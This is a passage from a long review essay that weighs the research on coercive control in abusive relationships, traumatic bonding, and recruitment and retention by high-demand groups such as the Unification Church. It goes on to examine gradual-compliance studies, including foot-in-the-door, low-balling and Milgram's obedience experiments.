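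Kassing and Collins explain the change as a response to risk. Small acts of independence, such as buying something or seeing a friend, brought humiliation or worse, so the women gradually gave them up to stay safe. On this view, a woman can lose much of her independence without ever deciding to give it up, because each decision is only about avoiding trouble that day. The accounts also show that slow change and open fear can occur together. Seven of the 15 women reported physical or sexual violence, and others described threats. One woman's partner said he would kill her if she left.

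These accounts cannot show how often control develops this way. The women volunteered from a support and advocacy group, where members may have learned to describe their experiences in similar terms. But the accounts do help explain how a woman can be unable to say when the relationship became abusive.

### Attachment to someone who causes harm

Fear and lack of money explain why leaving is hard, but not why some people long for a partner who hurt them. In 1981 the psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter proposed that certain kinds of abuse strengthen attachment, which they called traumatic bonding. According to *Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding* (Reid, Haskell and colleagues, 2013), the theory requires that one person have much more power than the other and that the abuse alternate with kind or neutral treatment.

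Gilbert Reyes, in the encyclopedia entry *Traumatic Bonding*, describes how learning theory would explain this. The abuser frightens or hurts the victim and stops when she complies, so complying brings relief. The abuser often then shows her affection. Because this kindness comes and goes, a bad week doesn't prove that the kindness has ended. Experiments have found that behaviour persists longer after rewards stop if the rewards had been irregular. If attachment works in a similar way, a partner who is sometimes loving could be harder to give up than one who was loving every day and then stopped.

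Dutton and Painter (1993), in *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships*, tested the theory by interviewing 75 women soon after they left abusive partners and again six months later. The women's attachment to their former partners fell by only about 27% in that time. The strongest predictors of how attached they still felt were how much the abuse had come and gone and how the balance of power had shifted. The total amount of abuse, its intermittency and the difference in power together accounted for 55% of the variation in attachment at the second interview.

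That association is strong for a study of this kind, and the theory predicts it, but it is a correlation among 75 people who had all left abusive partners. Without a group who had left ordinary relationships, we can't tell how much of the longing is what anyone might feel after a separation. A woman who still loves a man may also remember more of the good times, which would make the abuse seem more intermittent. Twenty years later, Reid and colleagues reported that no theory of such attachments was widely accepted and that there was no clear evidence of how many victims form them. Reyes also thinks the longing has not been studied rigorously enough for firm conclusions.

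In *The Invisible Abuser*, Lesiak and Gelsthorpe (2025) asked whether a victim's bond with an abuser depends on outside constraints. They interviewed 18 women in the United Kingdom who had their own incomes, reported no threats and said they had stayed only because of their feelings. Many compared the attachment to addiction, and three had moved to another city to avoid their former partner. One woman said her happy memories of the abusive relationship were better than anything in her earlier 12-year marriage. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe conclude that alternating care and cruelty can bind someone to an abuser without captivity or financial dependence.

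The study shows that such attachments exist without those constraints, but not what causes them. The researchers selected only strongly attached women, so they could not compare them with women who left after the same treatment. All 18 reported painful childhoods, which might matter as much as anything their partners did. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe argue that abusers create the attachment deliberately, but they interviewed none of the men, and a volatile man could produce the same alternation without planning it.

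### Persuasion or threat?

Coercive control can look like a series of small agreements, each of which the victim could have refused, or like a long threat whose visible results are those agreements. Which description is right depends partly on what coercion is, and it affects how much her agreement counts.

Under what Galoob and Sheley call the wrongful pressure model, coercion requires a threat that makes the victim feel pressure to comply. They argue that the model fails in cases like that of G.M., a woman in New York whose husband beat and raped her, tracked her movements and made her sell sex and buy drugs for him. Police arrested her six times in two years. Galoob and Sheley imagine a version in which, after years of abuse, the husband remarks that some drugs would be nice, and she gets them. In another version, she has adopted his goals as her own and feels no pressure. Under the wrongful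 pressure model, he coerces her in neither version, though he controls her at least as completely as if he had threatened her.

They prefer the philosopher Scott Anderson's account, in which coercion means using power to determine what someone else will or won't do, through constraints one can enforce. The clearest example is locking someone up, since a prisoner is confined whether or not she has tried the door. On this account, to judge whether a man coerces his partner, we should look more at the power he has built and how he uses it than at what she feels on a given day.

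Early on, a woman may see less of her friends simply because her partner offers affection and reassurance. Later, she may stay away because she fears what would happen if she started seeing them again. Evidence from attempts to leave supports this for at least some couples. McLindon and colleagues cite interviews with 15 survivors whose partners became more violent when the women fought back or tried to leave. They also cite Monckton Smith's study of 372 homicide records, in which the killing often followed the victim's withdrawal from the relationship. Homicides are extreme cases, but they show that a quiet period can depend on the victim's compliance.

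The 18 women whom Lesiak and Gelsthorpe interviewed fit the enforcement account less well. They reported no threats, their partners did not control their money, and in most cases the man left. A partner can withdraw affection, but everyone is free to do that, and needing someone is a normal part of love. These women seem better described as manipulated than coerced, unless enforcement includes withdrawing love, which would make many unhappy relationships coercive. The timelines cannot show how common each kind is, because the researchers counted threats, insults and isolation together as psychological abuse. So the 31% of women who reported only psychological abuse may include many whose partners threatened them.

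### What other people and institutions do

All of these accounts explain how a woman becomes trapped by what happens inside the relationship. Tolmie and colleagues argue that this is incomplete, because her safety also depends on what happens when she asks for help. They are especially critical of explanations based on her mental state. If she didn't call the police, a psychologist may conclude that trauma had paralysed her, when she may have judged correctly that calling would put her in more danger.

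Their main example is Terri Friesen, a Māori woman in New Zealand whose baby died in 1989 after her violent partner shook the child. By her account, the police told her that unless she confessed, they would take her two-year-old daughter into state care or send the girl home alone with him. She confessed falsely, and a court convicted her of manslaughter. Her partner admitted the killing in 1991, but the police did not reopen the case, and he was not convicted until 2002. The Court of Appeal quashed Friesen's conviction in 2018. Before then, neighbours shunned her and employers turned her down, which left her dependent on the state. She ran away from her partner about ten times, and each time he came after her with armed associates.

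When Friesen sought compensation, her lawyer attributed the confession to her fragile mental state, and the Minister of Justice refused the claim partly because she had no diagnosed mental disorder. Tolmie and colleagues think both were wrong to focus on her mental state, because she confessed for a good reason, to keep her daughter away from a man who hit children.

The case shows why the fact that someone stayed isn't enough to infer a traumatic bond. It doesn't refute traumatic bonding, since a woman can love her partner and also have nowhere safe to go. Tolmie and colleagues chose the case to illustrate their argument, so it can't show how often the authorities make things worse. In the Australian survey, about a third of the women included seeking help or telling someone about the abuse on their timelines, and on average this came slightly after their first attempt to leave.

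## How do high-demand groups recruit and keep members, and how often do they succeed?

High-demand groups invite strangers by the hundred, so researchers can count how many refuse. Nobody keeps a similar record of the people who met a controlling partner and lost interest. Of roughly 1,000 people who attended the Unification Church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979, about nine in ten never joined, and most of those who joined left within two years. Scholars who see joining such groups as a free choice often cite these figures, but some of their opponents also cite them as evidence of how well the pressure worked.

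### From Chinese prisons to new religions

The dispute began with studies of people who had no choice about taking part. In 1961 the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and the psychologist Edgar Schein each published a book on thought reform, the programme Chinese Communists used to try to change the beliefs of prisoners and others. Lifton listed eight conditions that make an environment "totalist". For example, those in charge control what information reaches people, demand repeated confession, teach a loaded vocabulary and treat doctrine as more reliable than personal experience.

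Prisoners complied with thought reform, but it rarely changed their beliefs. The psychologist Dick Anthony, a critic of brainwashing theories, counted only two of Lifton's 40 subjects and one or two of Schein's 15 who came out expressing sympathy for Communism, and none who became Communists. The sociologist Zablocki (2005), who defended his own version of brainwashing theory against Anthony, did not dispute this summary and agreed that thought reform did not convert people.

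By the 1970s, clinicians were applying the idea of brainwashing to young adults who had not been physically confined. The most notorious of the new religions was the Unification Church, whose followers, popularly known as Moonies, regarded its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, as a messiah. Richardson, in *A Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About New Religious Movements*, explains that proponents such as Margaret Singer adapted the theory by replacing physical coercion with psychological coercion, in which a group manipulates recruits through affection and guilt. They argued that this works better than force.

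Invitation may work better than force, which had achieved little, because a prisoner has good reason to hate the people instructing him, whereas someone who accepts an invitation to a weekend in the country probably likes the people who invited him. Ofshe and Singer (1986), in *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self*, also explained the process in more ordinary terms. A person accepts a new worldview, other members report on them, and the organisation punishes or rewards what they do until it can rely on them as its agent.

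In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, the sociologist Eileen Barker (2011) recalls that many worried parents heard that their adult children had been subjected to techniques almost nobody could resist or reverse. Some paid a "deprogrammer", sometimes tens of thousands of pounds or dollars, to kidnap their son or daughter and lock them up until they gave up the group. In 1987 a court convicted a committee member of FAIR, a British group that campaigned against cults, of kidnapping and injuring a 32-year-old Scientologist.

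In the same year, a board of the American Psychological Association rejected the *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion* by Singer, Goldstein and colleagues, which set out the critics' case. Introvigne (2022) writes in *Brainwashing* that most scholars of religion consider the theory pseudoscience and that most courts have rejected it, although the controversy continues.

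### Inside a recruitment weekend

Researchers who attended the workshops did not find prison-like conditions. For *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) spent a weekend at a Unification Church camp in northern California, posing as a schoolteacher who had come across it by chance. She was looking for hunger and exhaustion, but she slept until 8:30 or 9 and ate three meals a day plus snacks. She attended three lectures a day, each preceded and followed by singing to lift the mood. She thought the lecturers wanted people to learn their material rather than analyse it, and she never came close to believing it.

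The lectures affected her less than everything around them. Members kept praising her, a practice known as love bombing. When she mentioned that she liked to dance, they urged her to choreograph a number for the talent show, and at least a dozen people complimented her on it afterwards. She enjoyed the compliments even though she recognised the technique.

One evening, Galanti's discussion group took turns saying what they had liked best about the day. Her favorite part was the volleyball, but others had named a lecture or the film about the church, so she said she had enjoyed meeting a lot of nice people. This was true, and nobody had told her to say it, but she had begun to show the side of herself that the group admired.

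By Sunday she had grown fond of two of the women. The next step was a seven-day seminar, which is where Galanti thinks the process really begins. A guest does not have to believe anything to spend another week with people she likes, and if she stays long enough among people who all hold the same view, it will start to make sense to her. When a friend who had once been a member picked her up, she told him she had had a great time and asked him to remind her what was so bad about the Moonies.

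Galanti calls this socialisation and compares it with a summer of fieldwork in a Guatemalan village. After a month she could not remember her husband's voice, and she turned down weavings at $30 as too expensive, though similar ones would have cost well over $100 at home. Nobody in the village was trying to change her, whereas the members at the camp wanted her to join. Her account of the camp covers one weekend, and she was a sceptic with thirteen years of college, so it describes how the warmth feels but cannot show how often it persuades people to join.

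The psychiatrist Marc Galanter observed one of the church's two-day workshops and saw leaders discourage talk that strayed from the themes under discussion. The small groups contained enough existing members for the leaders to steer the conversation, so they could often suppress dissent before anyone expressed it. A guest with doubts would have had little chance of finding out that others shared them.

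How openly the church recruited varied by place and period. Galanter's conversations with members suggested that in the early 1970s, when recruitment peaked, the church brought in about half its new members by deception. Around San Francisco, recruiters generally hid what they were doing. By the time Galanti visited, the building had a sign outside, a member told her at the door whose followers they were, and she had to sign a release naming the church before she could go to the camp. She had expected lies, so this honesty lowered her guard.

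Sexton's (1984) *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of Barker's book of research on the church, reports that 18% of its American members did not realise it was Moon's until after they had joined. Christianity Today's *The Four Steps to Cultic Conversion* describes a pattern drawn from five groups, including the Hare Krishna movement and the People's Temple, in which the group welcomes newcomers warmly but may not yet have told them its name.

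A group can give its name and still hide what membership involves. Galanti heard from former members about long hours of fundraising, poverty, fear and guilt, none of which had come up during her weekend. A recruit may know whose church it is but not that joining means selling flowers in the street until late at night.

### How many joined

Barker got access to the church because a member asked whether she would study it. She insisted on independent funding and a list of the whole British membership, so that she could pick interviewees at random, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. She also tracked the more than a thousand people who signed up for the church's London workshops in 1979. By her account, 90% of them resisted the pressure to join, and most of those who did join left of their own accord within two years.

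*Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, a collection of mostly sceptical writing on the subject, summarises the more detailed figures in her 1989 guide to new religions. About 90% of the guests had no further involvement, 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later, in 1981. Secondhand versions vary. Sexton gives 10% for those who joined for more than a week, and the economist Laurence Iannaccone, also quoted in the collection, says "fewer than 25%", which is compatible with 8% but suggests a much higher figure.

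Barker concluded that people could resist the church's techniques and that the effects could be reversed. She notes that Galanter found much the same in a study of 104 potential converts in the United States. In her view, joining was much closer to a rational choice than to brainwashing.

She also did not find that members were especially suggestible. Western members were mostly middle-class people in their twenties, often from happy families. British members had more in common with a British comparison group than with European or American members. Members differed most from other people in their answers to a question about their ideals in life when the church first approached them. Members tended to say they had wanted "something" but did not know what.

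The psychologist Michael Langone and other critics consider the same 4% remarkably high. They compare it with the rallies of the evangelist Billy Graham, where about 1% of the audience came forward and then went home to their families and jobs. The church's recruits, by contrast, became full-time missionaries after a short workshop. The critics argue that the pressure can still trap people even if most escape it, and deny ever having claimed that it works on everyone.

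The success rate depends on which people you count. Anyone who agrees to a residential workshop is already more interested than most of a stadium crowd, so the comparison with Graham makes the church's methods look more effective than they are. Barker calculated that of everyone who visited one of the church's centres in 1979, at least 999 in every 1,000 were not members by the mid-1980s.

Neither percentage measures how much the pressure achieved. Barker's figures refute the deprogrammers' claim to families that hardly anyone could resist, but a technique can matter a great deal without working on most people. Measuring its effect would require knowing how many of the same guests would have joined after an ordinary weekend and a frank description of members' lives. If 75 of the 80 would have joined anyway, the love bombing did very little, but if only five would have, it led 75 people to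 join. Barker's comparison groups helped her find out what sort of person joins, not how much the workshop influenced them. To find that out, someone would have had to assign guests at random to a gentler workshop, and the church had no reason to allow that.

Researchers' sympathies may also have affected what they published. In a 1995 address, Barker admitted that social scientists, offended by deprogramming, had sometimes withheld unflattering information about the movements for fear that others would use it to justify the practice.

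### Keeping the people who join

Zablocki thought the argument about recruitment missed the point. His theory concerns what some groups do to members who have already joined. It has no hypothesis about how groups gain members, because he assumes that charismatic leaders and friendly followers can attract people by ordinary means.

He defines brainwashing as an observable process. A group with a charismatic leader isolates a member and strips away their old identity, largely through repeated confession. The member then comes to rely on the group for beliefs and affection, and finally feels reborn. Throughout, the group gives and withholds love and approval somewhat at random. The aim is to produce a "deployable agent", a person who obeys even when nobody is watching.

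A group would want members who obey without supervision because supervision is expensive, especially when members work far from home, as the Unification Church's travelling fundraisers did. Zablocki predicts that groups will use the process that produces such members only where it costs less than it saves on surveillance. He also suggests a way to tell blind obedience from sincere agreement when a group's beliefs are changing. Blindly obedient followers always change their beliefs after the leader does, and soon after, whereas among people who sincerely agree, a follower sometimes changes first.

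If the process works, it raises a member's exit cost, meaning what they feel they would lose by leaving. In principle, you could measure this by asking how large a bribe they would need to leave. Someone who would leave for $10,000 one year but would want $100,000 the next has become more tightly bound to the group. In cults, what members would lose is mostly emotional or spiritual, so in practice a researcher would need something like the questionnaires used to measure self-esteem. A high exit cost does not require a loss of free will, since people may be able to leave and still find it extremely hard.

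Stein's account of alternating love and fear suggests why this might work. A frightened person looks for comfort, and an isolated member can get it only from the people causing the fear. Zablocki also describes kindness alternating with its withdrawal, but puts less weight on fear and more on the member's need to belong.

In *Bounded Choice* (2004), the sociologist Janja Lalich compares Heaven's Gate with a radical political group she once belonged to. On whether members choose or are brainwashed, she argues that committed members do make decisions, and that these make sense given what they believe. But the leader's authority, the belief system, the rules and the pressure from other members have ruled out so many alternatives that members can see only the option the group wants.

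Bounded choice explains the fervent member, who doesn't want to leave, better than a theory based on threats does. But a contented monk also sees few alternatives to his life, and an outsider may struggle to tell whether his order narrowed his options or he simply has strong convictions. Researchers could at least try to measure what members would lose by leaving, though the monk might lose a great deal too.

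Zablocki compares cult members with battered wives who stay because they overestimate how bad leaving would be. The comparison is useful, but in many cases they do not seem to be overestimating. Some partners become more violent when a woman tries to leave, and members of high-demand groups may also be judging the consequences correctly. In 2025 a committee of the Parliament of Victoria, Australia, published *Lived experiences of cults and high-control groups*, which reports 317 people's responses to an anonymous questionnaire. About 82% reported pressure to stay or fear of punishment if they left. For most, the main pressure was the threat of expulsion followed by shunning, in which relatives and friends still in the group cut off all contact.

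A woman whose parents and children all belong to a high-demand group would lose them by leaving, whether or not anyone had remade her identity. So exit costs can be high even without brainwashing in Zablocki's sense. His *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) allows for this and treats brainwashing as only one source of exit costs.

### If leaving is so costly, why do so many leave?

Anthony objected that if totalist groups trap their members, fewer people should leave them than leave other new religions. Zablocki had acknowledged that there was no evidence of this, but he replied that turnover is the wrong measure, because an organisation can lose many members and still have a devoted core who hardly ever leave. He wanted researchers to measure each person's exit cost before and after the process.

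His reply is right about averages, but departures are still relevant. If the process makes leaving much harder, people who have been through it should leave less often than similar members who haven't. A group's overall turnover can't show this difference because it combines the two.

Surveys of former members help a little. Langone (2005) compared his own with an earlier one by Conway, Siegelman and Coggins.

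| | Conway, Siegelman and Coggins | Langone |
|---|---|---|
| Former members surveyed | 426 | 301 |
| Number of groups | 48 | 101 |
| From the Unification Church | 44% | 5% |
| Deprogrammed | 70% | 13% |
| Average age at joining | 21 | 24.8 |
| Average years in the group | 2.7 | 6.7 |

In Langone's survey, 60% of respondents had left without any intervention. Respondents had stayed nearly seven years on average, whereas Barker found that most recruits left within two. The results probably differ because the two studies counted different people. Barker followed guests from the start, including those who drifted away after a few weeks. Langone's respondents came from the network of people critical of cults, which someone who left after a month has little reason to contact.

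The studies suggest that groups can lose most recruits quickly and keep a minority for years. This pattern fits Zablocki's idea of a devoted core, but you would also expect it of a choir or a running club, where people who dislike it leave first and those it suits stay. Telling the two explanations apart would require measuring the same members over time. In his 2005 article, Zablocki aimed to show that his theory is testable and said he was not trying to prove that brainwashing happens in new religions.

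Barker's later research found that a large majority of the first generation born to Unification Church members have left, although their parents and many of their friends were probably in the church. Langone's 60% figure also suggests that leaving is common. The prospect of losing a lot by leaving seems to delay some people and stop others, but it does not make leaving rare.

### Joining without a workshop

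Many people took the Unification Church's methods to be typical because the church strongly influenced the debate. Langone explains that former members and their parents dominated the early campaign groups, and that many of the parents' children had passed through a camp at Booneville in California, where recruiters were unusually systematic and effective. Some English members of the church thought their American counterparts were fanatics. By the late 1980s, few new cases came from the church, and critics were hearing from people who had walked out of many kinds of groups that recruited very differently from Booneville.

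Some of these people had never thought they had been manipulated. Barker describes a FAIR meeting at which relatives pressed four former members of new religions to say how their groups had brainwashed them. They said that they had liked the ideology and the members' enthusiasm, and had later become disillusioned or wanted to move on. A woman in the audience shouted that she did not want to hear it. Their accounts may have been accurate, but guests at a workshop designed to hide its pressure might also have described it as pleasant.

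Evidence from Victoria suggests that families and friends now bring in more people than workshops do, at least among those who come forward. In a Parliament of Victoria questionnaire, 63% of respondents reported involvement through family connections, including birth, marriage or following a relative who had joined. About 38% named a friend or family member as the first contact, 22% reported involvement from birth, 12% mentioned a time of personal hardship, and about 10% mentioned a religious or spiritual event. Respondents could choose several answers, and 15% were describing the experience of someone close to them.

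The Parliament of Victoria's final inquiry report, *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (2026), drew on 291 submissions and eight days of hearings. Most people who described their own experiences to the committee had not thought they were being recruited. The committee found that involvement usually deepens gradually, that no single step looks extreme, and that groups conceal their intentions until they have won a newcomer's trust. It also found that online platforms are a growing route into groups.

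People who have suffered in a group are much more likely to write to such an inquiry than happy members or people who left on good terms. The evidence therefore shows how harmed people came to be involved, but not how often an invitation leads to membership, or membership to harm. *Anti-Cultism Down Under. 1. The Victorian Inquiry Report Release Debacle* (Doherty, 2026) calls the inquiry's conclusions biased and unsubstantiated. The article appeared in *Bitter Winter*, an online magazine that Introvigne edits, so it comes from one side of the old dispute. Barker measured how often one church's recruitment succeeded in 1979, but nobody has done so for these groups.

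Recruitment through relatives also makes it harder to say who is deceiving whom. The committee describes recruitment as deliberate, and one respondent to the questionnaire recalled a group whose recruiters posed as newcomers and reported on their new friends to their superiors. But a man who invites his sister to a meeting may believe it will help her, and may know no more than she does about what the group will ask of her in five years. Galanti thought the members who befriended her at the camp were both victims and victimisers.

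People born into a group never chose to join it. The committee considers words such as "recruitment" and "membership" misleading for children, whose parents or carers made the choice for them. Adult recruits who leave can try to return to their earlier lives, but people who grew up in the group have to build a life outside it for the first time.

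## Why do people agree to each small step?

Adults who join a high-demand group make choices, yet few of them choose the life they end up with. In *Cults and Persuasion* (2025), the psychologist Luigi Corvaglia tries to explain how both can be true. He disagrees both with critics of cults who talk as though members had lost the ability to choose and with defenders who treat choice as proof that nobody manipulated them. On his account, members choose every step freely, in the sense that a shopper freely buys what an advertisement has made attractive. Each step differs very little from the last, but the same people would have refused the final position if someone had offered it at the start.

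Corvaglia uses an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, who took it from Hans Christian Andersen. A farmer sets out to sell his horse but swaps it for a cow he likes better. He then trades the cow for a sheep, the sheep for a goose, the goose for a hen and the hen for a basket of rotten apples. He was happy with every trade, but he would hardly have traded the horse directly for rotten apples.

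### Why approval does not add up

A person may approve each move from one stage to the next, from their life before any of this (stage 0) to the end point (stage n). It does not follow that the person at stage 0 approves of stage n. It would follow if the person judged every move by the same consistent preferences, because someone who prefers a cow to a horse and a sheep to a cow should prefer a sheep to a horse. But each step changes the person a little before they judge the next one, so they never compare stage n with stage 0 by the standards they held at stage 0.

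Suppose a woman refuses any request that is more than 2 units beyond what seems normal to her, and whatever she last did becomes normal. She starts at 0. If someone asks her for 20, she refuses. If the same person asks for 2, then 4, then 6, she accepts each time, and the tenth request takes her to 20 without her ever changing or breaking her rule.

The result depends heavily on "normal" moving all the way to what she last did. Suppose instead that it always stays halfway between where she began and what she last did. She accepts 2, so normal becomes 1 and she will accept up to 3. Normal then becomes 1.5 and her limit 3.5. The requests can keep growing by smaller and smaller amounts, but they never pass 4. Anything that keeps part of her standard fixed, such as a sister who remembers what she used to think, limits how far small steps can take her. This may be one reason isolation so often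 accompanies stepwise influence.

A person whose standards stay the same can also accept every step without approving of the total, because not objecting to a step is weaker than preferring it. A man may think that one more evening a month for the group is too little to argue about, and think so twelve times. By then he is giving up about three evenings a week, which he would have argued against if the group had asked for it at the start.

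Corvaglia's *Persuasion in High-Control Groups* (2025) models recruitment as a game between a recruiter and a prospective member. It represents the change in the member's standards with λ, the weight the group's values have in the member's decisions, from 0 (none) to 1 (nothing else counts). In one example, the group's values favour obeying by 4 points, the member's own values favour refusing by 2, and praise from other members adds 1 point to obeying. Obeying is then ahead by 4λ − 2(1 − λ) + 1 = 6λ − 1, so the member obeys once λ passes one sixth, when their own values still count for five times as much as the group's. Without the praise, λ would have to pass one third. The numbers are made up, but the example shows how someone can give in long before being converted, and how much a little praise can lower the threshold.

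### Who is left at the end

Many people do leave. Barker took the small number of workshop guests who joined and stayed as evidence that the techniques were weak. But Corvaglia thinks the departures are part of how the process works, because the people who resist go home and the group keeps the most willing.

We cannot tell from dropout numbers alone whether small steps change people or only filter out those who would refuse. Suppose ten requests rise from 2 units to 20, and a quarter of the remaining people drop out at each one. Of 1,000 who begin, 750 accept the first request, about 563 the second, and about 56 the tenth (1,000 × 0.75¹⁰). This could be pure persuasion, if all 1,000 would at first accept no more than 2 units, a quarter leave each time for unrelated reasons such as a new job, and the steps make everyone who stays willing to accept more. Pure selection, in which nobody changes,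 could produce the same numbers. In that case, about 56 people would have accepted 20 units from the beginning, and the others' limits are spread so that each request is too much for a quarter of those still there.

Both versions produce the same count at every step, so a complete record of who left and when would not distinguish them. But if the group asked another 1,000 similar people for 20 units on the first day, everyone would refuse under pure persuasion, while about 56 would accept under pure selection. A low yield is therefore poor evidence that nobody was persuaded, as Barker's critics say, but it is equally poor evidence for Corvaglia's account. In practice people do not leave at a steady rate. In Galanter's study of the Unification Church, 74 of 104 guests went no further than the first two-day workshop, which fits either explanation.

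Corvaglia's more interesting claim is that selection makes persuasion easier, because once the doubters have gone, a newcomer hears only agreement. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match lines by length after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the actors in about 32% of their answers. When one actor gave the right answer, the errors fell by two thirds. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, objects that textbooks dwell on the conformity and neglect the 68% of answers in which people did not conform. That is a fair complaint about the textbooks, but the effect of a single ally matters more for a closed group, because a group that loses its doubters early has lost the people most likely to be a newcomer's allies.

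### Experiments with small requests

Testing the numerical example means comparing gradual with direct requests, which is easy when the requests are harmless. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned women in California and asked some of them a few questions about household soap. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the cupboards to list the products in the house. About 53% of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who got only the large request. In a second experiment, 76% of people who had earlier put up a small sign about safe driving agreed to a huge, ugly one on the front lawn, compared with 17% of people who had not been asked for anything before. Psychologists call making a small request before a larger one the foot-in-the-door technique.

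*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) tend to find small effects, and that no later study has matched the size of the original one. The researchers repeated the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. The technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland the first time, and had no significant effect in either country the second time. It has also failed with a request that involved some sacrifice, when Cialdini and Ascani used it to recruit blood donors in 1976.

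The usual explanation is that people who say yes come to see themselves as the sort of person who helps. The social psychologist Dariusz Dolinski objects that people get several requests on an ordinary day and turn some of them down, so it is hard to see how one yes to a stranger could still shape their self-image days later. His objection is weaker in a closed group or a controlling relationship, where most requests come from the same source and refusals are rare.

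In a related technique, low-balling, someone agrees to an attractive offer and only then learns its drawback. This is closer to hiding where the steps lead than the foot-in-the-door technique is, because the person would have wanted to know the drawback before answering. Burger and Caputo (2015) report that in Cialdini's first experiment, 18 of 34 people complied when asked to agree before hearing the drawback, compared with 7 of 29 who knew it from the start. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the low-ball compliance-gaining procedure* (2016) combined 23 studies with 4,733 participants and found an average correlation of 0.16, roughly the difference between 58% of people agreeing and 42%. Low-balling therefore seems to have a real but modest effect, and most of the people who agree to the full terms would have agreed anyway.

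### Milgram's 15-volt steps

Corvaglia relies most on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s. Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with research on memory and had to give a man in the next room a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake. The 30 switches went from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 65% of volunteers continued to 450 volts, as Uzelac and Yang recount in *Obedience to Authority*.

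People do not expect to go as far as they do. In *Shock Treatment*, a restaging of the experiments, people estimated on average that they would stop at about 146 volts, but participants reached an average of about 345. This is the best laboratory parallel to the claim that people would have refused the end point if asked in advance, although predicting what you would do is not the same as refusing a request.

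In 1985 Stephen Gilbert suggested that Milgram's obedience experiments had in effect used the foot-in-the-door technique repeatedly. Someone who has just given a 15-volt shock has little reason to refuse to give a 30-volt one, and each switch makes the next look normal. If this is right, people should refuse much more often when the first request is for a severe shock. In 2017 Grzyb and Doliński wrote in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* that nobody had yet shown this empirically. They tested it in two studies for *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2020). In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), they mention the small steps as one explanation among several and defend Milgram's own, which is that people stop feeling responsible when they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes.

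Milgram's original data cannot settle the question either. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) analysed 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% went to the maximum shock. Eight factors made a difference, including how close the participant was to the victim, how directive the experimenter was and whether other people pressed the participant to disobey. The size of the steps was not among them, because Milgram used the same series of shock switches throughout.

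Some steps also seem to matter more than others. When Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, he stopped at 150 volts, where the victim first demands to be let out, because most of Milgram's participants who had gone past that point had continued to the end. The voltage rose by the same amount at each switch, so the size of the increase doesn't explain why people stopped there. Apparently some people do stop when a request changes in kind, and those who carry on past such a moment usually don't stop later.

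These results have held up fairly well, within limits. Burger found that 70% were ready to go beyond 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's comparable version, a difference that could be due to chance. In Grzyb and Dolinski's 2025 experiment, 90% of 40 participants reached 150 volts under the usual procedure, compared with 77.5% of another 40 who had first taught the learner the material. This difference was not significant either, though a real one could have gone undetected in groups that small. Modern researchers stop at 150 volts for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how many people today would give 450. Lönnqvist adds that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high obedience, and that many of his participants doubted the shocks were real. The Polish researchers checked for such doubts in 2017 and say that nobody in their final sample had them.

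### Sliding into dishonesty

In *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman had people approve or reject someone else's estimates of the money in a jar. People were more likely to accept inflated estimates if the inflation had grown gradually over many rounds than if it had appeared abruptly. Harvard later found that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies, so this result needs more independent support than it otherwise would.

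*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis et al., 2017) reports four experiments in which people were more likely to commit a serious act of corruption when they could do so immediately than when they had worked up to it through minor ones.

The two results may be compatible. Gino and Bazerman's participants were judging another person's conduct, and a slow change is easy to miss. In the bribery experiments, people were deciding whether to do something profitable themselves, and people do not need to be led gradually towards something they already want. Grooming and coercive control lead people towards things they do not want, so the bribery result does not directly apply to them. It does show that small steps are not always the most effective method, which matters for the worked example, where small steps could not fail.

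### Putting off the refusal

A person can notice the drift and still not act on it. According to Corvaglia, refusing is unpleasant now, while the harm of carrying on is vague and in the future, so people plan to refuse later, when things get bad enough. Because each request is only slightly worse than the last, none seems like the one to refuse.

He adds that leaving gets harder with every step, and treats this as a cause of delay. On its own, this should make people leave sooner, since someone who sees that leaving will be harder next month has a reason to leave today. Suppose leaving causes 10 units of misery today or 11 tomorrow, and staying until then adds another 2. Waiting then means 13 units instead of 10, so a far-sighted member leaves now. But if tomorrow's misery feels only 70% as bad as today's, the 13 units feel like 9.1, and the member decides to leave tomorrow. The same thing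 happens tomorrow, when leaving feels like 11 and waiting feels like 9.8, and every day after that. The growing difficulty of leaving traps people only if they discount the future like this or do not see it coming, and a group that hides what membership involves makes them much less likely to see it coming.

Often the most immediate reason to agree is that saying no to someone's face is awkward. Milgram noted that his participants dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude". Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of the versions of his experiment in which about 55% of people continued to the end when stopping meant confronting the experimenter, and only about 11% when it did not. This difference is much bigger than any in the foot-in-the-door literature since 1966. It suggests that people often agree in the moment less because their self-image has changed than because they want to avoid a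 scene, and even someone whose standards have not changed at all may want that.

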